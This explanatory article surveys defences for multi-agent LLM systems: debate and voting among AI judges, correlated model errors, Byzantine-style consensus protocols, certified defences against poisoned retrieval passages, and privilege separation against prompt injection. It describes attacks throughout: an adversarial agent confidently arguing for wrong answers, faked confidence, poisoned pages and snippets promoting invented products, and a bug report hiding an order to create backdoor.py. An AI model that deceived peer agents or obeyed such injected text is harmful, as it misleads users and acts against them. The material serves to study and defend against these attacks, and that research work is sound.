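The first row shows why voting is attractive. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as more voters join.

One vote can change a majority decision only when the result is close. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven language models judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct. They split 4–3 on 98 of them, the only cases where changing one vote could reverse the decision. An attacker who controlled one judge would also need that judge to have been on the winning side, so on average the attacker could reverse about 9% of the 600 decisions. Even without an attack, the majority was right in only 65.3% of the 4–3 cases, compared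 with 85.5% of the others.

### Talking before voting

Many systems let agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the final vote, a method called multi-agent debate. An attacker who has one of seven votes and convinces three honest agents controls four votes, a majority.

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three agents that discussed hard maths problems for five rounds. When all three were honest copies of the model Llama-3.1-70B, their final answers were right 42% of the time. They then replaced one copy with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and instructed it to argue confidently for a plausible wrong answer. The accuracy of the two honest agents fell to 22%. The attacker had only one vote in three and could not outvote two honest agents who agreed, so it did the damage through its messages.

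Discussion can also correct mistakes. With an honest gpt-oss-120b in the same place, the honest agents' accuracy was 71%.

Some models are harder to mislead than others. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that all the honest agents had solved at first, and counted how often at least one of those agents ended with a wrong answer. This happened 13.6% of the time with three honest Llama agents and 30.8% of the time when one of the three was an attacker. With GPT-4.1, the attacker raised the rate only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

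Even without an attacker, discussion can remove useful disagreement. After their blind vote, Shu's seven judges saw one another's verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning. One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous decisions from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority the judges had seen. These figures cover 291 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and those pieces were easier than average.

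The judges' arguments accounted for little of the rise in unanimity. Asking the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts produced 79.6% of the rise, and showing them verdicts without reasons produced 91.5%. When Shu showed judges random verdicts with stock justifications, 89.5% of the resulting changes followed the random majority. An attacker who can fake several agents' verdicts may therefore not need a convincing argument.

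Collecting votes before any discussion prevents this kind of influence, but it also stops an honest, capable agent from correcting the others.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents that never communicate can still fail on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

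The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models' errors had been independent apart from some questions being harder than others, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

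k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the number of votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Identical copies that always err together have a correlation of 1, so they count as one vote however many there are. Kohli also tried methods that give more weight to the better judges, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual accuracy and the accuracy they would have if their errors were independent.

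Related models can act almost like identical copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99%. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so using better models may not make voting safer.

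Combining models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that check the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

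Suppose two models each accept 30% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept only from 16.6% to 14.5%, because both would accept 9% even if their errors were independent. Halving both error rates, with ρ still at 0.36, would lower that share to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations among 15 open models, the first for pairs from the same family and the second for pairs from different families. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. These figures come from classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families than within them. The large gain from adding an honest gpt-oss-120b to the Llama group may therefore have come more from that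 model's skill at maths than from its different origin.

Shared weaknesses also help attackers. A misleading document that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others, so an attacker may win all seven votes without controlling any of the agents.

### The classical limit of one third

In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals around a city must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine agent is one that may behave arbitrarily, through error or malice, and may even send different messages to different agents. The other agents don't know which one it is.

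A simple majority vote avoids that last difficulty by relying on a trusted party to collect every vote. If the agents can rely only on one another's messages, a classical result guarantees agreement only when fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. Seven agents can then withstand two attackers, instead of the three they could withstand with a simple majority vote. Unforgeable signatures relax this limit in some networks.

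Protocols of this kind typically accept an answer once 2F + 1 of 3F + 1 agents support it. With seven agents and F = 2, that means five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three members. At most two of those are Byzantine, so at least one honest agent belongs to both groups. Since an honest agent supports only one answer, two conflicting answers can't both reach five votes.

Classical agreement protocols guarantee agreement, which is useful for keeping copies of a bank's records consistent. Honest computers running the same program on the same records should produce the same output, so a different output is a sign of a fault. But honest language models often give different answers, and sometimes most of them are wrong. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that classical protocols don't account for how confident an agent is and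 can't evaluate what an answer means. On the 51 questions that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, a perfect agreement protocol would have returned the wrong answer even with no attacker.

### Three ways to weight the votes

Several systems from 2025 try to favour better answers by replacing equal votes with weights or scores. An attacker can then gain influence by manipulating whatever determines the weights.

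In CP-WBFT, a method from Zheng and colleagues, each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. If six agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.9 and an attacker gives a wrong one with a confidence of 1, all six switch to the wrong answer. The rule therefore does not limit the influence of an agent that lies about its confidence.

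In Zheng and colleagues' tests, one version of CP-WBFT was right on every question even when six of seven agents were Byzantine. But the Byzantine agents were only weaker models that did not try to deceive anyone. Each task had ten questions, which the researchers chose because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones wrong. The successful version also read each agent's confidence from its internal activity, which is impossible if someone else runs the agent and won't give access. When agents stated their own confidence and every agent was connected to every other, the group was right on nine of ten maths questions but only three of ten safety questions.

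*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Trusted MultiLLMN, which weights each agent's vote according to the agent's past quality and trustworthiness. A leader agent proposes an answer, and the others support it unless they consider their own answer better. The proposal passes if its supporters hold more than two thirds of the total weight.

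Fifteen volunteers rated ten models to set the starting quality weights, which ranged from 0.027 to 0.206. Luo and colleagues' proof allows for up to F bad agents among 3F + 1, but it assumes each bad agent has an equal share of the weight. On the quality weights alone, the two top-rated models hold 38%, so two bad agents out of ten could exceed the one-third limit. The security results come from simulations that use assumed trust weights instead of measured ones. Reputation also offers little protection if an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

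*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a leaderless system in which one group of agents writes answers and another group scores them on five criteria. The system combines the scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. As with an ordinary median, giving a more extreme score doesn't increase an evaluator's influence. The system then picks the answer with the highest combined score.

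In one test with eight honest evaluators, the method withstood six dishonest ones but failed against seven, even though the honest evaluators were still a majority. A likely reason is that the seven gave identical scores, while the honest evaluators disagreed. Honest evaluators also made mistakes. One wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0 out of 100 and one right answer only 55.6.

DecentLLMs answered 71% of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64% and 50% for two simulated systems in which agents voted on a leader's proposal. Agents in such systems can accept a mediocre proposal without considering better answers that other agents have.

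### Self-Anchored Consensus

In May 2026, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) proposed another approach in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Under Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores whatever confidence the senders report. Every agent first answers the question and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1. Each round then has four steps:

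1. **Broadcast.** Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours, the agents it has a direct link to.
2. **Score.** Each agent uses its own model to score every answer it has received.
3. **Filter.** Among the answers that score lower than its own, the agent discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. **Refine.** The agent reads the remaining answers and their scores, then writes a new answer or keeps its old one.

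Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8. It scores its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It discards the three lowest and considers the other three when it revises. Because the agent does the scoring itself, an attacker can't keep a bad answer from being discarded by claiming to be certain of it.

Here F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any reliable agent may have. Unreliable agents include attackers and honest agents that are wrong.

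SAC also requires a well-connected network. Lee and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. SAC needs the network to be (F + 1)-robust, so that some information can still pass between groups after every agent has discarded up to F messages.

For example, take two teams of seven agents, where each agent is connected to all its teammates but only one link joins the teams. No agent has more than one neighbour in the other team. If F is 1, the agents at the two ends of that link could discard each other's messages, and the teams could settle on different answers. In a complete graph, where every agent is connected to every other, robustness is half the number of agents, rounded up. Seven agents have a robustness of 4, so F can be at most 3.

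Under these conditions, every answer that a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. Suppose the agent discarded F answers and kept one that scores below every reliable answer. The discarded answers scored no higher than that one, so all F + 1 must have come from unreliable neighbours, but we assumed the agent has at most F of those. If the agent discarded fewer than F answers, every answer it kept scored at least as high as its own, which is reliable.

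This guarantee covers only scores, so a wrong answer that the agent finds convincing will pass the filter. SAC also doesn't set an influence bound L, because a single message that passes can still change the agent's whole answer.

### The seven-agent experiment

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents. In the main tests, each group had four strong models, two weaker but honest ones, and one attacker that always claimed a confidence of 1. They set F to 3 and ran six rounds. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after discussion on a complete graph. In the last row, the group had four strong agents and three attackers.

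| Test | Questions | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 30 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| Maths, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Maths (MATH-500), two small Qwen models | 500 | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Competition maths (HMMT-25), GPT-5.6-sol | 30 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

In the commonsense test, the attacker used false confidence to spread its wrong answers through nearly the whole group under CP-WBFT, while SAC kept accuracy at its starting level. A difference of a few points would mean little with only 30 questions, but a 55-point fall is far too large to be chance. The larger MATH-500 test shows the same pattern with a smaller gap.

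The attack was easy for SAC to resist, though. The attacker sent a weak model's answers to unrelated questions, which another agent can easily recognise as wrong. Its false confidence could hurt only CP-WBFT, since SAC ignores it. Plausible wrong answers, as in Nilayam and colleagues' tests, would be a harder test of the filter.

The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, a vote without discussion. In the competition maths test, all four honest agents solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. A majority vote at that point would therefore have been right on all 30 problems, by at least four votes to three. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right on 28.

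SAC also requires more model calls than a blind vote. Each agent makes one call for its first answer and two in each round, one to score its neighbours' answers and one to refine its own, so n agents make n(1 + 2T) calls over T rounds. Seven agents make 49 calls over three rounds and made 91 over the six rounds in the experiments, compared with seven for a blind vote. Each scoring call gets longer as an agent gains neighbours.

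SAC is more useful when honest agents start with different abilities and can learn from one another. In the MATH-500 test, the weaker agents improved from 42% to 55% and the stronger ones from 68% to 72%.

### A lone agent that is right

If one agent has the right answer and six agree on a wrong one, a majority vote returns the wrong answer. This can happen often when agents tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. This means the group outvoted at least one correct model on about 14% of the questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

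Discussion may not be enough for a lone agent with the right answer to overcome a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, while those facing a wrong majority did clearly worse.

CP-WBFT lets a lone agent win if it is the most confident, even if that agent is an attacker. Under SAC, the instructions for the refining step let a lone agent keep its answer if it believes the answer is correct, but it can convince the others only if their filters accept that answer. An agent that scores its own wrong answer at 0.9 and the right one at 0.2 may discard the right one in every round. Lee and colleagues call this kind of overconfidence a main weakness of the method. If the other six agents share the same misconception, the lone agent keeps its answer but loses the final vote.

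A dissenting vote can still serve as a warning. In Shu's blind round, at least one judge dissented in about two thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but after three rounds of discussion every wrong decision was unanimous. A developer can record the blind votes and check any disputed answer another way, such as by running the code. Shu tried a weaker version of this by replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial software test. Before discussion, this corrected 8 of 2,037 decisions, counting each possible replacement separately, and after discussion it changed none. The test had only one vote, so it could change the outcome only in a 4–3 split. If a check is more reliable than the agents, the developer can let it overrule the majority, and one correct agent may then be enough for the group to reach the right decision.

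## Can one web page be kept from deciding an answer?

When a model answers a question from several web pages, it usually reads them all together, so a single page can change the whole answer. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, has the model answer from each page on its own, so that software can count the answers as separate votes, as it can in a blind vote among AI agents. This method can prove that some answers are safe from one bad page, but it tends to lose facts that only one page contains and conclusions that require two pages.

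### How one page can override nine others

When someone asks a question, a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for the passages that best match it, often about ten, and pastes them into one prompt with the question. The model then uses them to write its answer, one token at a time.

Each token a model generates can depend on every word in the prompt. If the prompt contains ten passages, nothing limits each one to a tenth of the influence, so a single passage can change the answer completely. It may state a false fact or change how the model treats the other nine. In a prompt injection, the passage contains instructions, such as an order to ignore everything else. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, in which the passage leads the model to dismiss the right answer as outdated and give an invented newer one.

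In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) placed one poisoned passage among ten and tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models gave the attacker's answer to between 24% and 65% of questions, depending on the model, the questions and the attack.

A page's position in the search results can also matter. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) put a prompt injection in the top result, and the accuracy of the model Mistral-7B fell from 64% to 49%. The same kind of attack in the tenth result, which the search engine had ranked least relevant, cut accuracy to 12%.

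### A false article about hot dogs

In 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a blog post falsely claiming that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist, and got ChatGPT and Google to repeat the claim. He wrote in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that this took only 20 minutes. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explained that he had been following up a tip that one article on a personal website could be enough.

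An attacker probably has more influence on an obscure topic, because few accurate pages compete with the false one. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

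Companies have commercial reasons to try the same thing. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, June 2026) reported that peptide sellers were spamming a Reddit forum about biohacking to influence both systems.

### Thirteen words in a research report

A deep-research agent runs many searches for one question and writes a report with citations. Related searches often return the same pages, so running more searches may not dilute the influence of each page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (May 2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested whether an attacker could exploit this overlap by adding a comment to a popular page.

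The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open systems that used Google results and the model GPT-4o-mini. For each system and topic, they picked the page of user-generated content, such as a Reddit thread, that appeared most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to its search snippet, which is normally about 25 words long. The added words promoted an invented product or business. The researchers posted nothing on the live web.

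| | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent received the altered snippet | 76.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| All reports that mentioned the invented name | 37.1% | 30.7% | 21.7% |
| Reports that mentioned it after the agent received the snippet | 48.6% | 50.6% | 37.8% |

The words had far more influence than their share of the text would suggest. In Co-STORM, they typically made up about 0.1% of the text the searches returned, yet half the reports that could have mentioned the invented name did. Longer pages gave limited protection. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, the agents still mentioned the name in 30% to 53% of the runs in which they received an altered thread.

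The recommendation rate also varied by topic. Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in two thirds of the reports for which it received the snippet, but an invented cryptocurrency in 30%. In a separate test of 460 questions about supplements, it recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of reports.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack commercial systems without publishing false content, but they found that 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research were user-generated, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research.

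The researchers also tried several defences. Blocking all user-generated sites stops this attack, and it lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But it removes first-hand advice, which that score may not measure well. A filter for unnatural text would have made matters worse, because the poisoned snippets were more fluent than genuine ones. Comparing the finished reports with clean ones didn't reveal the attack either. They did not test a limit on each page's influence.

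### Answering from each page separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG to set such a limit. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the retrieved passages into separate groups. In the main tests, each of ten passages formed its own group.
2. Give the model the question and one group at a time. It answers from that group alone or says that it doesn't know.
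3. Combine the answers in a way that limits what any one group can contribute.

A bad passage can therefore affect only its own group's answer, just as a poisoned example affects only one model when a developer trains many models on separate data. The third step can't be a plain vote, because answers that differ only in wording, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", would again split the vote.

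One solution uses software to extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word doesn't help an attacker, because each answer can add only one to a word's count. The software then keeps the words whose counts reach a threshold. For short factual questions, the threshold is a fifth of the answers that gave any information, or three answers, whichever is lower. The model then answers the question again from the remaining words, without seeing the pages.

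Suppose seven of ten pages lead to "Everest", two contain nothing relevant, and an attacker's page leads to "Fuji". Eight answers contain information, so the threshold is 1.6 and a word must appear in at least two answers to be kept. This rule keeps "Everest" and removes "Fuji". The model that writes the final answer never receives the attacker's page or any instructions hidden in it.

The other solution, like Ghitu and Wicker's voting method, combines the answers one token at a time, and every group continues from the chosen token. For each group, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks the token with the highest average probability across the groups. No probability can exceed 1, so one of ten groups can contribute at most 0.1 to a token's average. This is the same limit, R/n, as for a clipped mean.

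If the nine honest groups contribute 0.61 to the average for "Everest" and 0.15 to the average for "K2", the attacker can raise the average for "K2" only to 0.25. In longer answers, when the two leading tokens have close averages, the system instead uses the token the model would choose without any pages.

### What the certificate proves

A RobustRAG certificate gives the minimum quality of the answer to a test question, whatever an attacker writes in up to F passages. For a factual question, it shows that the answer will be right under any such attack.

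With keyword counts, the software finds the worst case by examining the words from the honest pages. Suppose there is one bad passage and a word must appear in two answers to be kept. Words in two or more honest answers are always kept, words in none are never kept, and words in exactly one are kept only if the attacker repeats them. The software has the model answer from every combination of these undecided words and issues a certificate only if all the answers are right. It doesn't attempt this with more than 15 undecided words, since 15 already allow 32,768 combinations.

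This calculation needs clean pages and a known right answer, so it measures how well the system does on a test set. A live system can't certify its answer to a new question this way, because some of the pages it retrieves may already be poisoned.

The table shows the results for 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. The model was Mistral-7B, and in each attack, one of the ten passages was bad.

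| | Ordinary system | Keyword counts | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 69% | 71% | 62% |
| Accuracy with a false fact | 16% | 72% | 56% |
| Accuracy with a prompt injection | 5% | 72% | 57% |
| Certified accuracy | None | 38% | 37% |

For 38 of the 100 questions, no single inserted passage could make the system answer wrongly when it used keyword counts. It also got many of the other questions right under the two attacks, but a better attack might change those answers. Certified accuracy fell as the number of bad passages rose and reached zero when five of the ten passages were bad.

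Xiang and colleagues got these results with older models (Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5). Current models may extract facts better or resist false pages more often, so the percentages may change, but the limit on each group's contribution does not depend on the model.

### Methods that choose which pages to trust

Reducing each page to a few keywords or probabilities discards much of its content. Several later methods instead try to identify trustworthy pages and let the model use more of their text.

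ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each page separately, but a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers are consistent, using search rank to break ties, and gives those pages in full to the first model together. With GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG was right 76% of the time without an attack and 70% to 76% when one of ten pages contained a prompt injection. RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack and 68% to 70% with the injection. The difference was larger for short biographies, where ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 without an attack and RobustRAG scored 61.

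Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a bad page becomes very small as the number of pages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the pages are bad and the second model rarely misses a contradiction. But if a bad page does get through, the model reads it alongside the others and nothing limits its influence.

RAGSentinel, from August 2026, has the same weakness. It uses a separate model to turn each page's effect on the question into a list of numbers, finds the centre of these effects with a geometric median, and keeps at most half of the pages, favouring those nearest the centre. Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every bad page if most pages are honest and the bad pages' numbers are clearly separated from the honest pages' numbers. An attacker may be able to prevent that separation by choosing the right wording. In the paper's main tests, one bad passage among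 ten succeeded at most 11% of the time.

PRA-RAG, from July 2026, forms every combination of, for example, three passages out of eight and represents each combination as a list of numbers called an embedding. It then selects a combination whose embedding is close to those of more than half of the others, and passes a weighted average of its three passages' embeddings to the model. The guarantee requires combinations with no bad passages to outnumber the rest. Eight passages give 56 combinations, of which 35 are clean if one passage is bad but only 20 if two are, so the guarantee covers only one bad passage.

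On web-search questions with a 20% poisoning rate, PRA-RAG answered 68% correctly with the model Vicuna-7B (the paper's abstract gives 71%), and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. RobustRAG answered 40% correctly, and the attack succeeded 7% of the time. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG was slightly more accurate, at 66% compared with 63%, but the attack succeeded 12% of the time against RobustRAG and 1% against PRA-RAG. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 for RobustRAG.

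PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far the embedding can turn, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same. In the Vicuna test, the average limit was 1.91 radians, or about 109 degrees out of a possible 180, so the proof allows a very large change in meaning. The evidence that the answers are safe comes mainly from how the system performed against the attacks Tan and colleagues tried.

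### A question that needs two pages

Suppose someone asks where the founder of a company was born. One page names the founder but not her birthplace, and another gives her birthplace but doesn't mention the company. A model given both pages can answer easily. RobustRAG has the model answer from each page separately, so it outputs "I don't know" both times, and the system has no answers to combine.

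Larger groups help only if the two pages end up together. If software divided ten pages into pairs at random, this would happen one time in nine. Larger groups also mean fewer votes, so each bad group has more influence.

Quan and colleagues compared RobustRAG with an ordinary system on three sets of questions, including HotpotQA, whose questions require more than one fact. The table shows accuracy with the model Qwen-2.5-7B and one type of attack.

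| Questions | Ordinary, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Ordinary, one bad passage | RobustRAG, one bad passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO (web searches) | 77% | 76% | 52% | 72% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 69% | 63% | 54% | 58% |
| HotpotQA | 71% | 55% | 35% | 54% |

Across the three models tested, RobustRAG reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by 16 to 21 percentage points when there was no attack. Based on the figures in the table, it would raise average accuracy on HotpotQA only if attackers targeted more than about 46% of questions, compared with about 5% on MS-MARCO. But an answer chosen by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary mistake, so average accuracy isn't the only consideration.

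Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts. The system could first search for the company's founder, then for that person's birthplace. Each part would still need several honest pages. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) similarly identifies an unsettled fact that the answer depends on and searches for evidence about it. In 48 test cases, this improved 8 results and worsened 1, raising what the paper calls safe accuracy by 14.6 points. The gain came from cases that needed two facts.

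### A fact on one specialist page

Suppose a medicines regulator has corrected a recommended dose from 50 mg to 5 mg, but nine other pages still give the old figure. An ordinary system might favour the regulator's page and answer correctly. Under RobustRAG, "50 mg" appears in nine answers and "5 mg" in one, so the software removes the correct dose.

ReliabilityRAG would make the same mistake on these ten pages. The nine outdated pages form the largest consistent set, and the system uses search rank only to break ties, so it would reject the regulator's page even if that page ranked first. A developer could give certain sources extra weight, but an attacker who took control of one of them would get that weight too.

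If the other nine pages don't give a dose, however, only one answer contains any information, so the threshold falls to 0.2 and "5 mg" stays. But a false dose from a lone attacker would also stay, because counting pages cannot distinguish it from a correct one.

### When honest pages are outnumbered

Xiang and colleagues accept that RobustRAG can work only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, they argue, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. Honest pages without relevant information don't count, so ten search results may include only two or three that count.

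Under their settings for short answers, a word needs only one vote when five or fewer answers give any information, so a single false page can put its keyword in front of the model that writes the final answer. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (October 2026) tested single poisoned documents against a defence modelled on RobustRAG. The attack succeeded on 43%, 39% and 20% of the targeted questions in three datasets. The certificates cover only some questions, so these results don't contradict them, but they do show how vulnerable the remaining questions can be.

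As with other caps, one actor can also control several units, so a publisher with six of the ten pages would have six votes. An attacker may also take over an otherwise honest page's vote by adding a comment to a popular Reddit thread, as in the attack that Zhang and colleagues simulated. Filters that look for coordinated pages also have trouble, because honest pages that closely agree can look like a coordinated attack, as *GuardRAG* (2026) acknowledges.

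## Does restricting what a tool can return restrict what it can cause?

An AI agent often has to act on a single email, bug report or product page, so it can't rely on a majority vote among sources, as a model can when it answers from ten separate passages. A developer can instead restrict the form of the information the agent gets from that source, for example to a number or a choice from a short list. This stops the source from giving the agent new instructions, but a false number can still lead the agent to do something harmful that it was allowed to do.

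### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives the user's request and the data it needs as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which words are instructions and which are data. Prompt injection exploits this. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs. Someone submits a report about an insecure hash function and adds a request to create a file called backdoor.py. The agent may fix the bug and also create the file.

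Injected instructions are more dangerous when an agent has tools that can do real harm, such as sending email or running commands. Developers have trained models to ignore or detect these instructions, but attackers can keep rewording them until one gets through. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

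### A model that reads and a model that acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes things between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

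1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an order to delete everything, the order reaches only a model that can't delete anything. An attacker can still use the summary to deceive the user, for instance by including an instruction to paste private data into a website. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

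*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind found. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. An instruction hidden in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out its original plan, but sends the document to the attacker.

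In DeepMind's system, CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks it against security rules. One rule might let the agent email trusted addresses freely but require the user's approval for any address that came from an untrusted document. The DeepMind researchers say this does not fully solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain the rules, and people who receive many approval requests tend to accept them all.

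*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a related system called FIDES, which stopped every attack in a standard set of tests, but only when its rules were on. With the rules off, every design tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through.

### Numbers and choices instead of text

Hiding data from an agent doesn't work when the agent has to base its decisions on that data. A bug-fixing agent that can't learn anything from the bug report has to guess what is wrong. Willison's original proposal allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that sorts text into fixed categories, because software can check that the output is one of those categories.

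Jacob and colleagues extended this exception into a general method, type-directed privilege separation. The quarantined model may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has written. It can't pass on free text, but it can store text in a variable that the privileged model never reads.

They tested the method on three agents:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.
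- **Calendar.** The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of suggested time slots. The privileged model compares them with the user's calendar.
- **Bug fixing.** The quarantined model reports the type of bug and the files and line numbers that look suspicious. A planning model that has not seen the bug report writes three possible repair plans, and a judge that has seen it returns only the number of the best one. The privileged model then makes the repair.

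| Agent | Attacker's aim | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that worked, unprotected | Attacks that worked, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Drive the agent away from a product | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | Obtain the user's private calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | Add an unwanted file | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

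The protection did not measurably reduce performance in the first two tasks, where the agent mostly needs a few numbers or time slots. In the third, the number of bugs fixed fell from 123 to 81 out of 180. The zeros in the last column are expected from the design, because the injected sentences never reach the model that acts.

### Counting the outcomes

A developer can measure how much choice a tool's output gives an attacker by counting the values the output can take. *Quantification of Integrity*, by Clarkson and Schneider, describes earlier work that defines an attacker's influence over a program as the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A base-2 logarithm gives the influence in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of outputs the attacker can choose from.

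| What the quarantined model may return | Possible outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Two such scores | 121 | 6.9 |
| One of the 63 hourly slots in the calendar test | 63 | 6.0 |
| An ordered list of 20 such slots | about 10^36 | 120 |

These limits hold even if the attacker fully controls the quarantined model. They also add up over repeated use. An agent that asks 20 true-or-false questions about an attacker's web page gives the attacker up to 20 bits, enough to choose among about a million sequences of answers. Clarkson and Schneider point out that this total is only an upper limit, because later outputs may repeat information from earlier ones.

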